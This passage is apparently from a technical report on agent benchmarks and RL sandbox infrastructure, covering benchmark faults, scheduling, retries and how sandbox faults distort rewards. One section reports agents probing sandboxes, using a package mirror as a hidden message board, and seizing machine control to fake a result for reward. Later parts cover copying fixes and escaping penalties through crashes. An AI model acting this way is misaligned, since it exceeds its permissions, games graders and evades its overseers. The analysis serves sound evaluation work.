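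Tests that cover too little explain only some of the passes. The agent-assisted review found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers named it as the most common issue in 9.4%, or about 69. Even if a model passed all of these tasks, at least 26 of its passes by the first count, or 36 by the second, would still have come from tasks with other kinds of fault.

Some of these passes could come from honest work. A model may guess the function name that the tests expect from the project's naming conventions, and a strict test may reject many correct answers but not all. Other passes may rely on the official fix, which a model can remember from training or copy from the project's version history.

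OpenAI found clear signs that models had memorized material from SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a setting called edit_only that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task, for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model produced a complete official fix word for word. Memorization is therefore a weaker explanation for the 80.3%. There is more direct evidence for copying from version history, because Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in mid-June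 after finding that some models had done this.

A benchmark score can also look plausible when some of the passes behind it are suspect. If all 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, below that limit, but GPT-5.2 had passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible for it to solve. A developer could keep a few tasks known to be impossible as a check, because any pass on them needs an explanation. But such tasks can also lead agents to look for ways to cheat.

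### How unsolvable tasks change an agent's behaviour

ExploitGym is a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to find a weakness in a program and write code that exploits it. Its creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were never solved by any model. During the runs that led to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, agents taking the test used a package mirror as a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 198 unsolved ones, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

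OpenAI concludes that these impossible tasks were a significant factor in leading agents to probe their sandboxes and eventually find the message board. The figures are consistent with this conclusion, but they do not distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones. Agents rarely gave up, and their chance of joining the board could rise with the task's difficulty and how much they reasoned. A solvable task that took just as long might have had a similar effect.

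Agents had started leaving messages during training, also when files were missing. Four days after the spreadsheet task with the Google Drive links, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note on the package mirror asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

Training can also reward the wrong response to an unsolvable task. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a specific update time on a practice social media site. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly. The post showed the right time, so the grader gave a positive reward. When every honest attempt at a task fails, the training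 algorithm can reinforce only successes like this. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over the course of one of the training runs behind the model that drove the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the scale of its runs make it hard to ensure that every task has an intended solution. To catch some of these faults automatically, a developer can pause any task that no attempt has passed and run the reference solution in the same sandbox. If the solution fails, the task needs repair before another agent sees it. If it passes, the task is hard but possible, and worth keeping in a test of dangerous capabilities because tasks that current models can't solve leave room to measure stronger ones. The developer could also let agents report that a task is impossible and give them credit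 when they are right, so that an honest attempt at a faulty task can still succeed.

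## Running thousands of sandboxes at once

Developers often have to start thousands of copies of a task environment within seconds, on machines that are already busy. Even if the environment is well designed, a copy that starts late or runs slowly may cause the model to fail a task it could have solved.

### Bursts, idle time and many different images

One unit of DSec serves three million sandboxes on a typical day, an average of about 35 a second. Huang and colleagues report a peak of more than 5,000 creations a second, over 140 times the average. At that peak rate, creating the 32,000 sandboxes for one of the largest jobs takes about six seconds, even if no other job is creating any. Amazon's load is much smaller but also uneven. When two training runs started together, requests to its Sandman service reached 132 in one second, while the average for that group of runs was 1.8 a second.

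At its busiest, the DSec unit holds about 380,000 sandboxes, or roughly 2,400 on each of its nearly 160 nodes. Most are waiting for the model to write its next command. About 90% use no more than 5% of the processing power they request, averaged over their lifetimes. The platform can't delete a waiting sandbox, because the sandbox holds the files the agent has edited and the programs it has started. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes, and 1% last more than three hours. As a result, memory tends to fill up while the processors are mostly idle.

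The sandboxes also need many different disk images. In one week in early 2026, the images and layers in use on DSec took up more than 130 TB, far more than one node can store. Within a job, the median container image was used by three sandboxes and the median microVM image by one. A node that keeps a copy of an image after one rollout is therefore unlikely to reuse it for the next.

Some developers can avoid this problem by using one image for everything. According to *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, separate images for thousands of software tasks can take up to 6 TB, while a single shared image takes about 1.1 GB and lets the model install whatever else it needs. A shared image works for a chemistry question but not for a bug that appears only with particular library versions, and it makes every rollout depend on the package mirror. Epoch AI points out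 that each question in SWE-bench needs its own image. Cloud machines created for a single evaluation would have to build all of these images on every run, unless a registry stores finished copies.

### Choosing a machine for each sandbox

DSec's scheduler ignores nodes that are unhealthy or lack the right hardware. It then picks a few of the remaining nodes at random and chooses the least loaded of them. The scheduler receives load figures only at intervals, so if it always chose the least loaded node in the whole cluster, it could send thousands of requests to the same node between two updates. Random choice spreads them out, and the scheduler also adds its own recent placements to the reported loads. The chosen node makes the final capacity check. If it is too full, it refuses the sandbox and the scheduler tries another node.

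Yan and colleagues tested spreading on Amazon's cluster by starting 1,000 sandboxes at ten a second, once spread across the nodes and once with the default placement of Kubernetes, the software that manages the cluster. The default put up to 65 sandboxes on one node, and 254 failed to get a network address at the first attempt. With spreading, no node received more than three and none failed this way. 99% of the sandboxes were ready within 8 seconds, compared with 57 seconds under the default. The researchers ran each method only once, so other changes in the cluster may explain part of the difference.

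Spreading does not help if requests arrive faster than the cluster's shared services can process them. In another trial, Yan and colleagues sent 10,000 requests at once through agent-sandbox, an open-source sandbox manager. It delivered 1,124 usable sandboxes with its default settings and 6,459 with automatic retries. It delivered all 10,000 only when the client also limited how fast it sent requests. Sandman, which limits the request rate by default, delivered all 10,000 in 308 seconds. Its engineers had tuned it more than its competitors, so the trial is better evidence for limiting the rate than for Sandman's speed. At Amazon, one evaluation without a limit disrupted sandbox creation for other jobs. Limiting each job separately is not enough, because many jobs can start together.

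A cluster can still run out of room. When more than 80% of DSec's own capacity is in use, the scheduler sends some new containers to rented cloud machines. DeepSeek has copied 30 TB of image data to the cloud in advance, and only the 70% of container tasks whose files are covered by that data can move. In one unit, 200 cloud machines handle about 30% of the overflow at peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sandbox service that also uses several locations and providers. When the service creates a sandbox, it reports which cluster holds it, and later commands go straight to that cluster. A tester who compares two models on such a system should check that both ran on a similar mix of machines, especially if tasks have tight time limits.

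### Loading only the data that a task reads

Most of the data in an image is never read. The Java images that DeepSeek sampled were 12.1 GB, and running containers read about 1.1 GB (9.2%) of that. Across images in five programming languages, the share ranged from 4.2% to 13.3%. DSec therefore keeps images on a shared file system and fetches data only when a program reads it. The shared system is fast for large reads but slow for small ones. For containers, each node keeps its own copy of the index of file names and locations, fetches file contents in large blocks, and writes the agent's changes to its local disk.

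DeepSeek tested loading images on demand with a burst of 8,192 containers from a real evaluation workload on 10 nodes. It compared this with downloading each image in full and with storing every image on the nodes beforehand. Loading on demand finished all tasks in about 35 minutes, as fast as storing the images beforehand. Full downloads took over 60 minutes because they delayed container creation for the first 20 minutes. They also wrote more than 1,600 GB to each node's disk, compared with about 700 GB for loading on demand.

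This experiment and DeepSeek's tests of memory and processor sharing ran on a separate 10-node test cluster. The figures for daily volume and peak loads come from the production system. DeepSeek's engineers took both sets of measurements on their own platform.

Amazon decided against loading on demand because it would need extra software on every node. Its training runs used only 24 to 88 task images each, so nodes could reuse their copies. A grading sandbox took a median of 4.1 seconds to create when the image was already on the node, compared with 17.4 seconds when the node had to download it. Amazon also tried starting grading sandboxes in advance. This cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the sandboxes reserved 2.46 times as much processor time, mostly while unused. Starting sandboxes in advance makes even less sense on DSec, where many images are used for only one or two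 sandboxes.

With on-demand loading, a command may stall in the middle of a rollout if the shared file system slows down, whereas a full download causes most of its delay before the agent starts. Testers therefore need to record slow file reads as well as slow starts.

### Sharing memory and processors

Because most sandboxes are idle, a developer can allocate them more memory and processing power in total than the node has. This is called overcommitting, and it works unless too many sandboxes become busy at once.

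Letting microVMs share the host's copy of a file cut peak memory by 40.2%, but in production DSec does this only for read-only layers. Sharing needs bookkeeping memory equal to 1/64 of the disk's size, so a 128 GB disk would use 2 GB, about as much as an average microVM has at DSec's highest density. For large writable disks, DSec instead relies on returning unused memory to the host.

DSec shares processors by dividing sandboxes into those that are sensitive to delays, such as a game-playing agent with a fixed time per move, and those that can wait. The ones that can wait run only when no delay-sensitive task needs the processor. Delay-sensitive tasks can still be slowed down, because one processor core can run two threads at once, and the threads compete for the same circuits. For example, a compiler on one thread can slow a chess program on the other. DSec also uses a Linux feature called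 core scheduling, which keeps unrelated work off the second thread.

Huang and colleagues tested these protections with a chess program while other work used up to half the node's capacity. At the highest load, each step of the unprotected program took 45.2% longer than when it ran alone. The priority rule alone improved its speed by at most 3.4%. Adding core scheduling cut the slowdown to 17.3%. The remaining slowdown came mainly from lower clock speeds and competition for memory bandwidth and cache. Huang and colleagues consider it tolerable, and it may be for a time limit on chess moves. But in a benchmark that scores programs on speed, a 17% error could change which of two programs wins.

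Amazon does not overcommit, even though a sample of 198 of its sandboxes used an average of only 10.5% of the processing power and 1.9% of the memory they requested. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs in three groups of training runs. At that cost, a developer may accept idle reserved resources in return for steadier timing.

Processors and memory account for a larger share of the cost of running agents when the model is cheaper. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these components made up 16.4% of the total cost on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

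### How crowding becomes a wrong score

On a crowded machine, a sandbox may time out, lose a process or run its tools slowly. All of these can look like failures by the model.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports that 6–7% of all rollouts became invalid because sandboxes timed out. Disks on the machines running the sandboxes were about 95% full at peak times, so the system was deleting old data almost continuously, which slowed the sandboxes. After engineers made the system remove unneeded images earlier, disk use fell to about 60% and the share of invalid rollouts to below 1%. If a model would normally solve 70% of its tasks, random timeouts in 6.5% of rollouts would lower its score to about 65.5%.

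The team first blamed the training algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. A later audit of sampled rollouts found that about 16% contained at least one sandbox failure, and fixes brought the error rate below 2%. Some of these failures came from software bugs, such as environment variables that made graders return the wrong result, rather than from crowding.

Memory limits can also end a process. *AgentCgroup* (2026) explains that a sandbox's memory demand changes from one command to the next, because a compiler may need gigabytes while reading a file needs very little. Linux has a soft memory limit, which slows a program while the system recovers memory, and a hard limit, which can kill the program. If the compiler is killed, an agent may conclude that the code is broken and start changing a correct file. Raising the limits can prevent this, but memory limits can also affect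 benchmark scores.

A task can time out before the agent starts work. Yan and colleagues checked 280 tasks, allowing 120 seconds for each sandbox to become ready. Nine tasks ended without a grading verdict because the limit included the image download. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, sets a separate time limit for each stage, so a slow start does not use up the agent's working time. It also stops a rollout early when there is a setup error, so it can distinguish setup errors from model failures.

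Infrastructure errors often cluster by time or machine, while a model's failures tend to cluster by task. In one group of 39 Amazon training runs, only 69.5% of attempts to start an agent session obtained a sandbox, counting retries as new attempts. The failures were concentrated in 12 runs affected by incidents, and in the other 27 runs, 99.7% of attempts obtained a sandbox. A tester can look for such patterns by plotting timeouts and killed processes by node, hour and number of neighbouring sandboxes. Running the reference solutions at full load is a more direct check, since any new failure must come from the tests or the system.

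### Tasks whose result depends on speed

In the benchmark AlgoTune, an agent rewrites an algorithm to make it faster and times different versions in its sandbox. Busy neighbouring sandboxes can slow down the better version while the agent is timing it, so the agent may discard that version. Li and colleagues use the term "tool-call fidelity" for how well a shared machine preserves the results and running times of an agent's commands. To measure it, they replay a command five times on a machine with reserved resources. The command passes if it takes less than 10% longer on a shared machine than in the slowest of those five runs.

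Their system, TideSand, shares the machine but delays some commands so that each has enough resources when it runs. The model's replies pass through a proxy, which holds any reply containing a demanding command until enough resources are free. To the agent, the wait looks like a slow reply from the model, and it doesn't count towards the command's running time.

TideSand predicts how many processor cores a command will need from the highest use during the sandbox's last three demanding commands. If the prediction is at least half of the sandbox's limit, TideSand reserves the full limit. It releases the command when

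U + P + r ≤ 0.7 × C

Here C is the number of cores on the machine, U is the number in use, and r is the reservation for the new command. P covers commands released in the last 10 seconds whose full use does not yet show in the measurements. Without P, TideSand could release a burst of commands to the same free cores. The test machine had 56 cores for sandboxes, so the threshold was 39.2. If 30 cores are in use and P is 4, a command that needs 8 has to wait because the total would be 42, but one that needs 4 can start because the total would be 38. TideSand does a similar check for memory bandwidth.

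When memory is nearly full, TideSand moves data to disk from sandboxes that are waiting for the model, then loads it back before their next command. It also takes snapshots before some demanding commands. If the machine stays overloaded for three seconds, TideSand can stop one of these commands, restore the snapshot and run the command again later. It did this to at most 0.44% of commands in the tests.

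Li and colleagues tested TideSand by replaying recorded sessions from two models on three benchmarks. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as a system that reserved each sandbox's full resources, with similar fidelity. They also rescored identical AlgoTune solutions for 32 tasks and compared the scores with those from a run with reserved resources:

| How the machine was shared | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
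|---|---|---|
| Reserved resources, second run | +1% | 5% |
| TideSand | −4% | 14% |
| Ordinary overcommitting | +77% | 278% |

The programs were the same in every case, so the differences came from the running conditions. Crowding can raise a score as well as lower it. For example, if a benchmark divides the old program's running time by the new one's, a delay that affects only the old program raises the score.

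Li and colleagues describe the drop from 77% to 4% as a 19-fold reduction in error. But the 77% average has a standard error of about 49 percentage points, because there were only 32 tasks and the spread was wide. The much smaller spread under TideSand is stronger evidence that it helps than the drop in the average.

The test has other limits. Li and colleagues compared TideSand with their own version of overcommitting, which resembles DSec's but lacks its protections for delay-sensitive tasks. The sessions were recordings, so the agents could not react to different timings. If a task had an overall time limit, TideSand's delays would use up part of it unless the clock stopped while a command waited. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a message that a command has already sent outside the sandbox.

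A simpler option is to let the agent work on a shared machine and time its final program on a reserved one. DSec does something similar for speed tests of GPU programs. It compiles the code on ordinary processors, then gives each test exclusive use of part of a GPU. Reserving hardware for the final test protects the score, but timings the agent takes on the shared machine can still mislead it.

### Health checks, retries and resuming long runs

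DSec regularly checks the health of its nodes and keeps a communication channel open to each container and virtual machine. If a channel closes, DSec marks that sandbox as failed. Each sandbox also has a time limit, so an abandoned one does not hold memory indefinitely.

A platform also has to clean up after abandoned requests. If a training program gives up on a slow request and sends another, the cluster may complete both. In one Amazon stress test, 5,904 leftover sandboxes stayed up until the system cleared them at the end. Leftover sandboxes take space from active rollouts and can cause more timeouts. Sandman therefore tracks each request until it finishes, even if the training program has stopped waiting, and then keeps the sandbox for later use or deletes it.

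DeepSeek runs several copies of each package mirror behind one network address. If a copy stops responding, the network sends its traffic to the others within seconds. DeepSeek also regularly resets its cluster-level services to check that it can rebuild them from their stored configuration.

Retries can distort a score if they depend on the result. Suppose a model solves a task half the time. If the system reruns every failed attempt once and keeps the better result, the success rate rises to 75%. A retry should therefore require evidence of a system fault. *iCoder-27B* (2026) retries only after errors on a fixed list. If the system still cannot judge the rollout, it records −1, which cannot be confused with a real score between 0 and 1. *SWE-Master* (2026) leaves rollouts out of training if their containers fail to start, and *ClawGym II* (2026) does the same after explicit sandbox failures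 such as connection errors.

Discarding every crashed rollout would be a mistake, because the agent can cause a crash. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a system for training agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The system counts an infinite loop written by the agent as a failure, but discards the rollout when the server causes the crash. According to the paper, no known method separates the two perfectly when the agent can run any code. Before the developers made the environment more reliable and added this rule, training runs levelled off at a task completion score of about 47. Comparable runs later reached 73–74. This was not a controlled experiment, so other changes may have contributed.

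In an evaluation, discarding failed rollouts can also bias the score. Tasks that need a lot of memory may be harder and crash more often, so leaving them out would make the model look better. The tester should rerun these tasks with more memory and report how many still have no result.

It is usually safe to retry a request for a new sandbox, but not a command. A command that timed out may have done part of its work, and running it again could add the same row to a database twice. Sandman therefore sends each command only once.

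Restarting a rollout that has run for hours means repeating that work, so some systems resume it instead. According to *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering interrupted rollouts, the files, running programs and model's context must all come from the same point in the run. Otherwise, the context may record a change that is missing from the restored files.

DeepSeek's earlier method kept a log of commands and their results. After an interruption, the platform returned the recorded result of each finished command instead of running it again. Since the harness moved into the sandbox with V4.1, an interrupted job can reconnect without replaying the log, and the platform can pause the sandbox until then to free memory. Huang and colleagues did not include this method in their experiments, so they give no figures for how often rollouts resume correctly.

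## Connecting sandboxes to a training run

An RL run uses the grader's verdicts to update the model, so a sandbox fault can change what the model learns. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on that model, describes a standard training algorithm and credits essentially all of the gains to better tasks and environments. This is the company's own judgement, but it helps explain why developers work so hard on connecting the sandboxes to the training program.

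### One step of training

A training step begins with a batch of tasks. *Explore More, Drift Less* describes a fairly small run that trained the open model Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks. Each step ran every task 32 times, for a total of 2,880 rollouts, and took an average of 28 minutes on 64 GPUs.

The rollouts of one task form a group. The algorithm compares them with one another, so they should start from the same state. For this reason, *ME-VLM* (2026), on a model for robots and other agents, describes a system that starts each rollout of a task from an equivalent snapshot and resets or discards the environment afterward. If one sandbox held a package that the others lacked, its rollout might succeed because of the package, and the algorithm would credit the model's actions instead.

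The grader then gives each rollout a reward. In the AppWorld run, this was 1 if the result passed every test and 0 otherwise. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Amazon also uses, turns the rewards into advantages:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the rollout's reward, m is the group's average reward, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four of eight rollouts fix the leap-year bug. The average is 0.5, so r − m is +0.5 for a correct rollout and −0.5 for a wrong one. The standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

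Finally, the algorithm updates the model to make what it wrote in the correct rollouts more likely and what it wrote in the wrong ones less likely. The update skips the sandbox's output, which the model did not write. GRPO uses the group average to measure how hard the task is for the current model, so it does not need a second model to predict that.

If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If the model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, a group of n rollouts contains both a success and a failure with probability

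1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in 8 rollouts and an 81% chance in 32. When only one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so a single lucky attempt can dominate the update. The AppWorld run scored 79.5 on new tasks with groups of 32, and a similar run with groups of 8 scored 63.1. The second run also used a quarter as many rollouts in total, so group size may not explain the whole difference. Larger groups require the sandbox platform to start more copies of the same environment at once.

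The training program also needs an exact record of what the model wrote. Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by numbers. If the rollout software saves only the text, the training program has to convert it back into tokens and may split a word differently. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which presents an open training method, describes two more errors. Software that formats the whole conversation again at each turn can change earlier turns without warning. And if the harness repairs a faulty command, for example by adding a missing bracket, the algorithm may train the model on text the model didn't write. The Rufus-Air system avoids all three errors by passing the original token numbers to the training program.

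### Why long rollouts lead to asynchronous training

The simplest schedule finishes every rollout in a batch, updates the model and then starts the next batch, so each step lasts as long as its slowest rollout. If 2,880 rollouts took as long as DSec's containers do, half would finish within 18 minutes, but about 29 would still be running after three hours. Most of the GPUs would be nearly idle while the last rollouts finished.

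In asynchronous training, the model learns from finished rollouts without waiting for the rest to finish. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software from RadixArk that runs rollouts and training on separate GPUs. Finished groups of rollouts go into a buffer, and the training program takes a batch when it needs one. DeepSeek uses the same GPUs for both jobs. Once enough rollouts have finished, its system pauses the others at the next token, trains the model and then lets them continue. The sandboxes of the paused rollouts have to keep their state until the rollouts resume.

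DeepSeek tried three rules for starting new rollouts. Adding a whole batch at a time made the training measurements swing sharply. Starting a new group only when an earlier group had finished left the system waiting for slow rollouts. The third rule, which DeepSeek now uses, counts finished rollouts from any group, so with groups of eight, the system starts the next task as soon as any eight rollouts have finished. Miles uses a similar rule by default.

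Slow sandboxes can still hold up training. Yan and colleagues point out that a rollout waiting for a sandbox takes up one of a limited number of places, so fewer rollouts finish per hour. In Miles, if the buffer's queue is always empty, the rollouts are too slow, and if it is always full, the training program is too slow. Before buying more GPUs, a developer who sees an empty queue should check how long the sandboxes take to start and to run commands.

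Asynchronous training also changes which rollouts the model learns from. Short rollouts finish first, so they dominate the early batches. DeepSeek corrects for this by limiting how many rollouts from each dataset run at once and by discarding some short ones that finish early. Time limits can have a more lasting effect. Miles drops a whole group if one of its rollouts exceeds the collection time limit, then retries the task later or discards it. If slow sandboxes cause these timeouts, training may lose its longest tasks even though the model could have solved them.

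### Rollouts that span several versions of the model

During a long rollout, the training program may update the model several times. Version 10 might read the date library's code, version 11 might edit it, and version 12 might run the tests. The algorithm then uses the result to update version 13, which might have acted differently at each point.

Training algorithms partly correct for this with the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability under the earlier version that generated it. If the probability has risen from 20% to 30%, the ratio is 1.5. Algorithms usually limit the ratio's influence. With a limit of 0.2, a token from a successful rollout stops affecting the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2. The calculation requires the original probabilities, so the rollout software in *Rufus-Air* returns each token with its probability.

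A model made of many "experts" processes each token with only a few of them. If the training program uses different experts from those that produced the token, it may calculate a different probability, which makes the ratio wrong. DeepSeek therefore also records which experts produced each part of a rollout and uses the same ones in training, even when the rollout came from several versions of the model.

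Developers also limit how old the data can be. DeepSeek caps the share that comes from earlier versions of the model and ignores tokens that are too old. Miles measures a group's age from the oldest version that generated any part of it. If the current version is 13 and one turn came from version 10, the group's age is 3, even if version 12 generated everything else. Miles checks the age when the training program collects the group, because groups continue to age in the buffer. These limits most affect long rollouts, which span the most versions. A strict limit therefore discards many rollouts from the long tasks that asynchronous training was meant to accommodate. Loosening it keeps more of them, but the model then trains on behaviour it may no longer show.

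It is unclear how harmful old data is to the model. The AppWorld run avoided the problem by making one update from each batch and then collecting new rollouts. In a comparison run, the algorithm split each batch in half and made two updates, so the second used rollouts from a slightly older model. That run scored 62.1 on new tasks, compared with 79.5 for the run with one update per batch. But it also made twice as many updates, each based on half as much data, and *Explore More, Drift Less* does not attribute the lower score to the age of the data. DeepSeek uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its RL training, so the method can produce strong models.

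### Recovering from an interruption

A training job on DeepSeek's cluster can lose its GPUs at any time, either because more urgent work needs them or because hardware fails. To resume an interrupted rollout, the system needs the text the model has produced so far, the harness's place in the task, and the sandbox's files and running programs.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the previous generation of models, describes how the system saves each token to a log as soon as the model produces it. For a planned interruption, the system also saves the model's working memory, called the KV cache, so generation can continue from the same token. After a hardware failure, it can rebuild the cache from the logged tokens.

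Restarting unfinished responses from scratch would be simpler, but it would bias training towards short ones. Suppose half of a model's responses take one minute, half take ten, and an interruption comes after five minutes, when only the short ones have finished. If the system restarts the rest, half of the new responses will be short, so 75% of the final set will be short. Restarting whole agent rollouts would have a similar effect, because an interruption is more likely to hit the long ones.

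Before V4.1, DeepSeek ran the agent loop inside the GPU job. This loop is the part of the harness that gets the model's next action and has the sandbox carry it out. When the job lost its GPUs, the loop ended, but the sandbox remained, with the agent's changes intact. After the restart, the training program restored its own saved state of the rollout, which could be older than the sandbox's state. It then reissued the commands, and if a command had already run, DSec returned the logged result instead of running it again. Engineers could also use the log to see which command had caused each change.

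This method split the rollout's state between the training program and the sandbox, so the program had to reconcile the two parts after every interruption. From V4.1, the agent loop runs on DSec, outside the GPU job, and a separate worker container manages it. Huang and colleagues call the worker and the agent's sandbox the "single source of truth" for the rollout. An interruption therefore stops the model from generating new text but does not end the loop, and the job can reconnect when it gets GPUs again. This simplifies recovery but adds the tampering risk that comes with a harness inside the sandbox.

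Sandboxes waiting for an interrupted job still use memory, so the training program has DSec pause them. For a container, DSec freezes the running programs, moves their memory to disk and frees the space. To resume the container, DSec starts loading the memory back and unfreezes the programs. For a microVM, DSec saves the memory and execution state in a snapshot, then shuts the machine down. To resume, DSec starts a new microVM from the snapshot. In both cases, the next request to the sandbox resumes it automatically.

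A pause may still affect the task. If a practice website logs users out after ten minutes, an agent that resumes an hour later may be logged out. Connections to services outside the sandbox may also have closed. A developer can check for these problems by pausing a sandbox halfway through a reference solution, resuming it an hour later and seeing whether the solution still passes.

Pausing a sandbox does not protect it if the sandbox fails. *Belayer* handles such failures by regularly saving the container's files together with the state of its running programs. In its tests, this made recovery much faster and added little overhead when nothing failed. Recovery restores only what is inside the container, not changes the agent made elsewhere.

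### When a sandbox fault enters the reward

Suppose again that four of the eight leap-year rollouts fix the bug, but two of those four have sandboxes that crash before grading. If the system gives crashed rollouts a score of 0, the group average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The two crashed rollouts get −0.25 when they should have got +0.5, so the algorithm makes correct work less likely. The table shows r − m for each kind of rollout. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the size of these numbers but not their signs.

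| Treatment of the two crashes | Group average | Correct and graded | Correct but crashed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crashes happen | 0.5 | +0.5 | – | −0.5 |
| Score them 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Score them −0.2 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Exclude them after averaging | 0.25 | +0.75 | No effect | −0.25 |
| Exclude them before averaging | 0.33 | +0.67 | No effect | −0.33 |

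Excluding the crashes before averaging removes the false penalty and brings the other advantages closer to their correct values, but doesn't fully restore them, because the group has lost two of its successes. The AppWorld system excludes faults before averaging. If it excluded them only afterward, the two false zeros would still distort the other six advantages. Rerunning the two lost attempts would bring the group back to eight but take more time.

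Faults do the most damage on tasks that the model has already mastered. If all eight rollouts are correct, the group should have no effect on the model. If one crashes and scores 0, it falls 0.875 below the group's average, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of about −2.6. Everything the model learns from that group comes from the crash. As the model masters more of its training tasks, such groups can make up a growing share of what it learns from.

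Even a low fault rate affects many groups. Kuaishou reported a timeout rate of 6–7% in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*. If timeouts happened independently at that rate, about 42% of groups of eight would contain at least one invalid rollout. At 1%, about 8% would. In practice faults tend to cluster, so they would affect fewer groups but invalidate more rollouts in each.

If crashed rollouts are excluded from training, a model that causes crashes can avoid penalties. Suppose a model solves a task only occasionally, and some of its attempts use up all the memory in the sandbox. If the system attributes these crashes to the server, it excludes those rollouts. Whenever another rollout in the group succeeds, the algorithm then penalises only the rollouts that ended with a wrong answer. This makes wrong answers less likely, so crashes can become relatively more common even though the algorithm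 never directly rewards them and the model may not intend them. Training can also reinforce deliberate cheating when the grader rewards it.

Developers handle this risk differently. DeepSeek counts a crash caused by the agent as a failed rollout and also sends what it calls a "repercussion" signal to the training program. The AppWorld system, whose code is due for release under the name AlibabaResearch, scores such a crash as 0, the same as a wrong answer. It excludes a rollout only if its server software attributes the fault to the server, for example when a process died because another rollout had used up the memory.

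For a second run, on software bugs, the same researchers gave −0.2 to any rollout that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, and 0 to a patch that failed the tests. Crashing therefore scores worse than a wrong answer, so the model gains nothing by crashing. But the penalty also makes it more harmful to misidentify the cause of a failure. In the leap-year example, two correct rollouts would get a total of −0.4 if the system wrongly attributed their failures to the agent.

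Miles can discard a group of attempts that times out, whatever the cause, so an agent that stalls could remove its own failures from training, along with the other attempts in its group. iCoder-27B uses a fixed list of system errors to decide on retries. Such a list is easier to audit than a general rule, but it will miss new kinds of fault.

The AppWorld researchers did not record how many rollouts their system excluded at each step, so they acknowledge that they can't measure how exclusion affected the result. Other developers should log this number by task, machine and checkpoint. If exclusions rise on one machine, that machine is probably the cause. If they rise with each checkpoint on the same tasks while the load stays constant, the model may be learning to cause them. The developer can then retrain briefly with every excluded rollout scored 0 and see whether the crashes become less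 common.

### Testing checkpoints during the run

A rising training reward does not show that the model is getting better at new tasks. In seven versions of the AppWorld run, the average training reward ended between 0.93 and 1.00, but scores on new tasks ranged from 62.1 to 79.5. Developers therefore test checkpoints on held-out tasks, which the training run doesn't use.

A model can learn about a project from its other bugs, so leaving out only the exact test tasks may not be enough. For its run on software bugs, *Explore More, Drift Less* removed every training task from any project that appears in SWE-bench Verified, which left 5,639 tasks from 1,667 projects. This excluded useful training data from popular projects, but made it less likely that a higher score came from familiarity with the code.

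The tests should cover the skills that the run is meant to improve. DeepSeek tracked V4.1's progress on coding benchmarks including DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. When it trained the model with several harnesses at once, it also plotted a separate score for each. Separate scores can reveal a loss in one harness that a gain in another would hide in a combined score.

How often to test depends mainly on how many rollouts testing adds to the run. AppWorld's main test has 168 tasks, so running each one four times takes 672 rollouts. Doing this every ten training steps would add about 2% to the 28,800 rollouts in those steps. The run on software bugs used only 1,024 rollouts per step, and running all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times takes 2,000, so testing every ten steps would add about 20%. In that case, a developer could test a small fixed sample often and the full set only at major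 checkpoints.

In the last stage of training V4.1, DeepSeek tracked the model's abilities continuously and could change the mix of training data in response. This is sensible, but tests that guide training are no longer independent evidence of the model's abilities. The developer therefore needs another set of tasks that nobody looks at until training ends.

To compare checkpoints, the developer has to keep the harness fixed. DeepSeek ran one version of V4.1 with eight harness configurations, using the same tasks and model settings. Scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. DeepSeek presents these results as evidence that the model works well with different harnesses. But a developer who changed the harness between two checkpoints could mistake a difference of nearly nine points caused by the harness for learning.

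Other settings also affect a model's score, even when its weights stay the same. Raising V4.1's reasoning effort from 25 to 100 increased its DeepSWE score from 66.0% to 74.2%. The final AppWorld checkpoint scored 79.5 with up to 50 turns per task, and 86.9 when it had up to 100 turns, more room for text, and different sampling settings.

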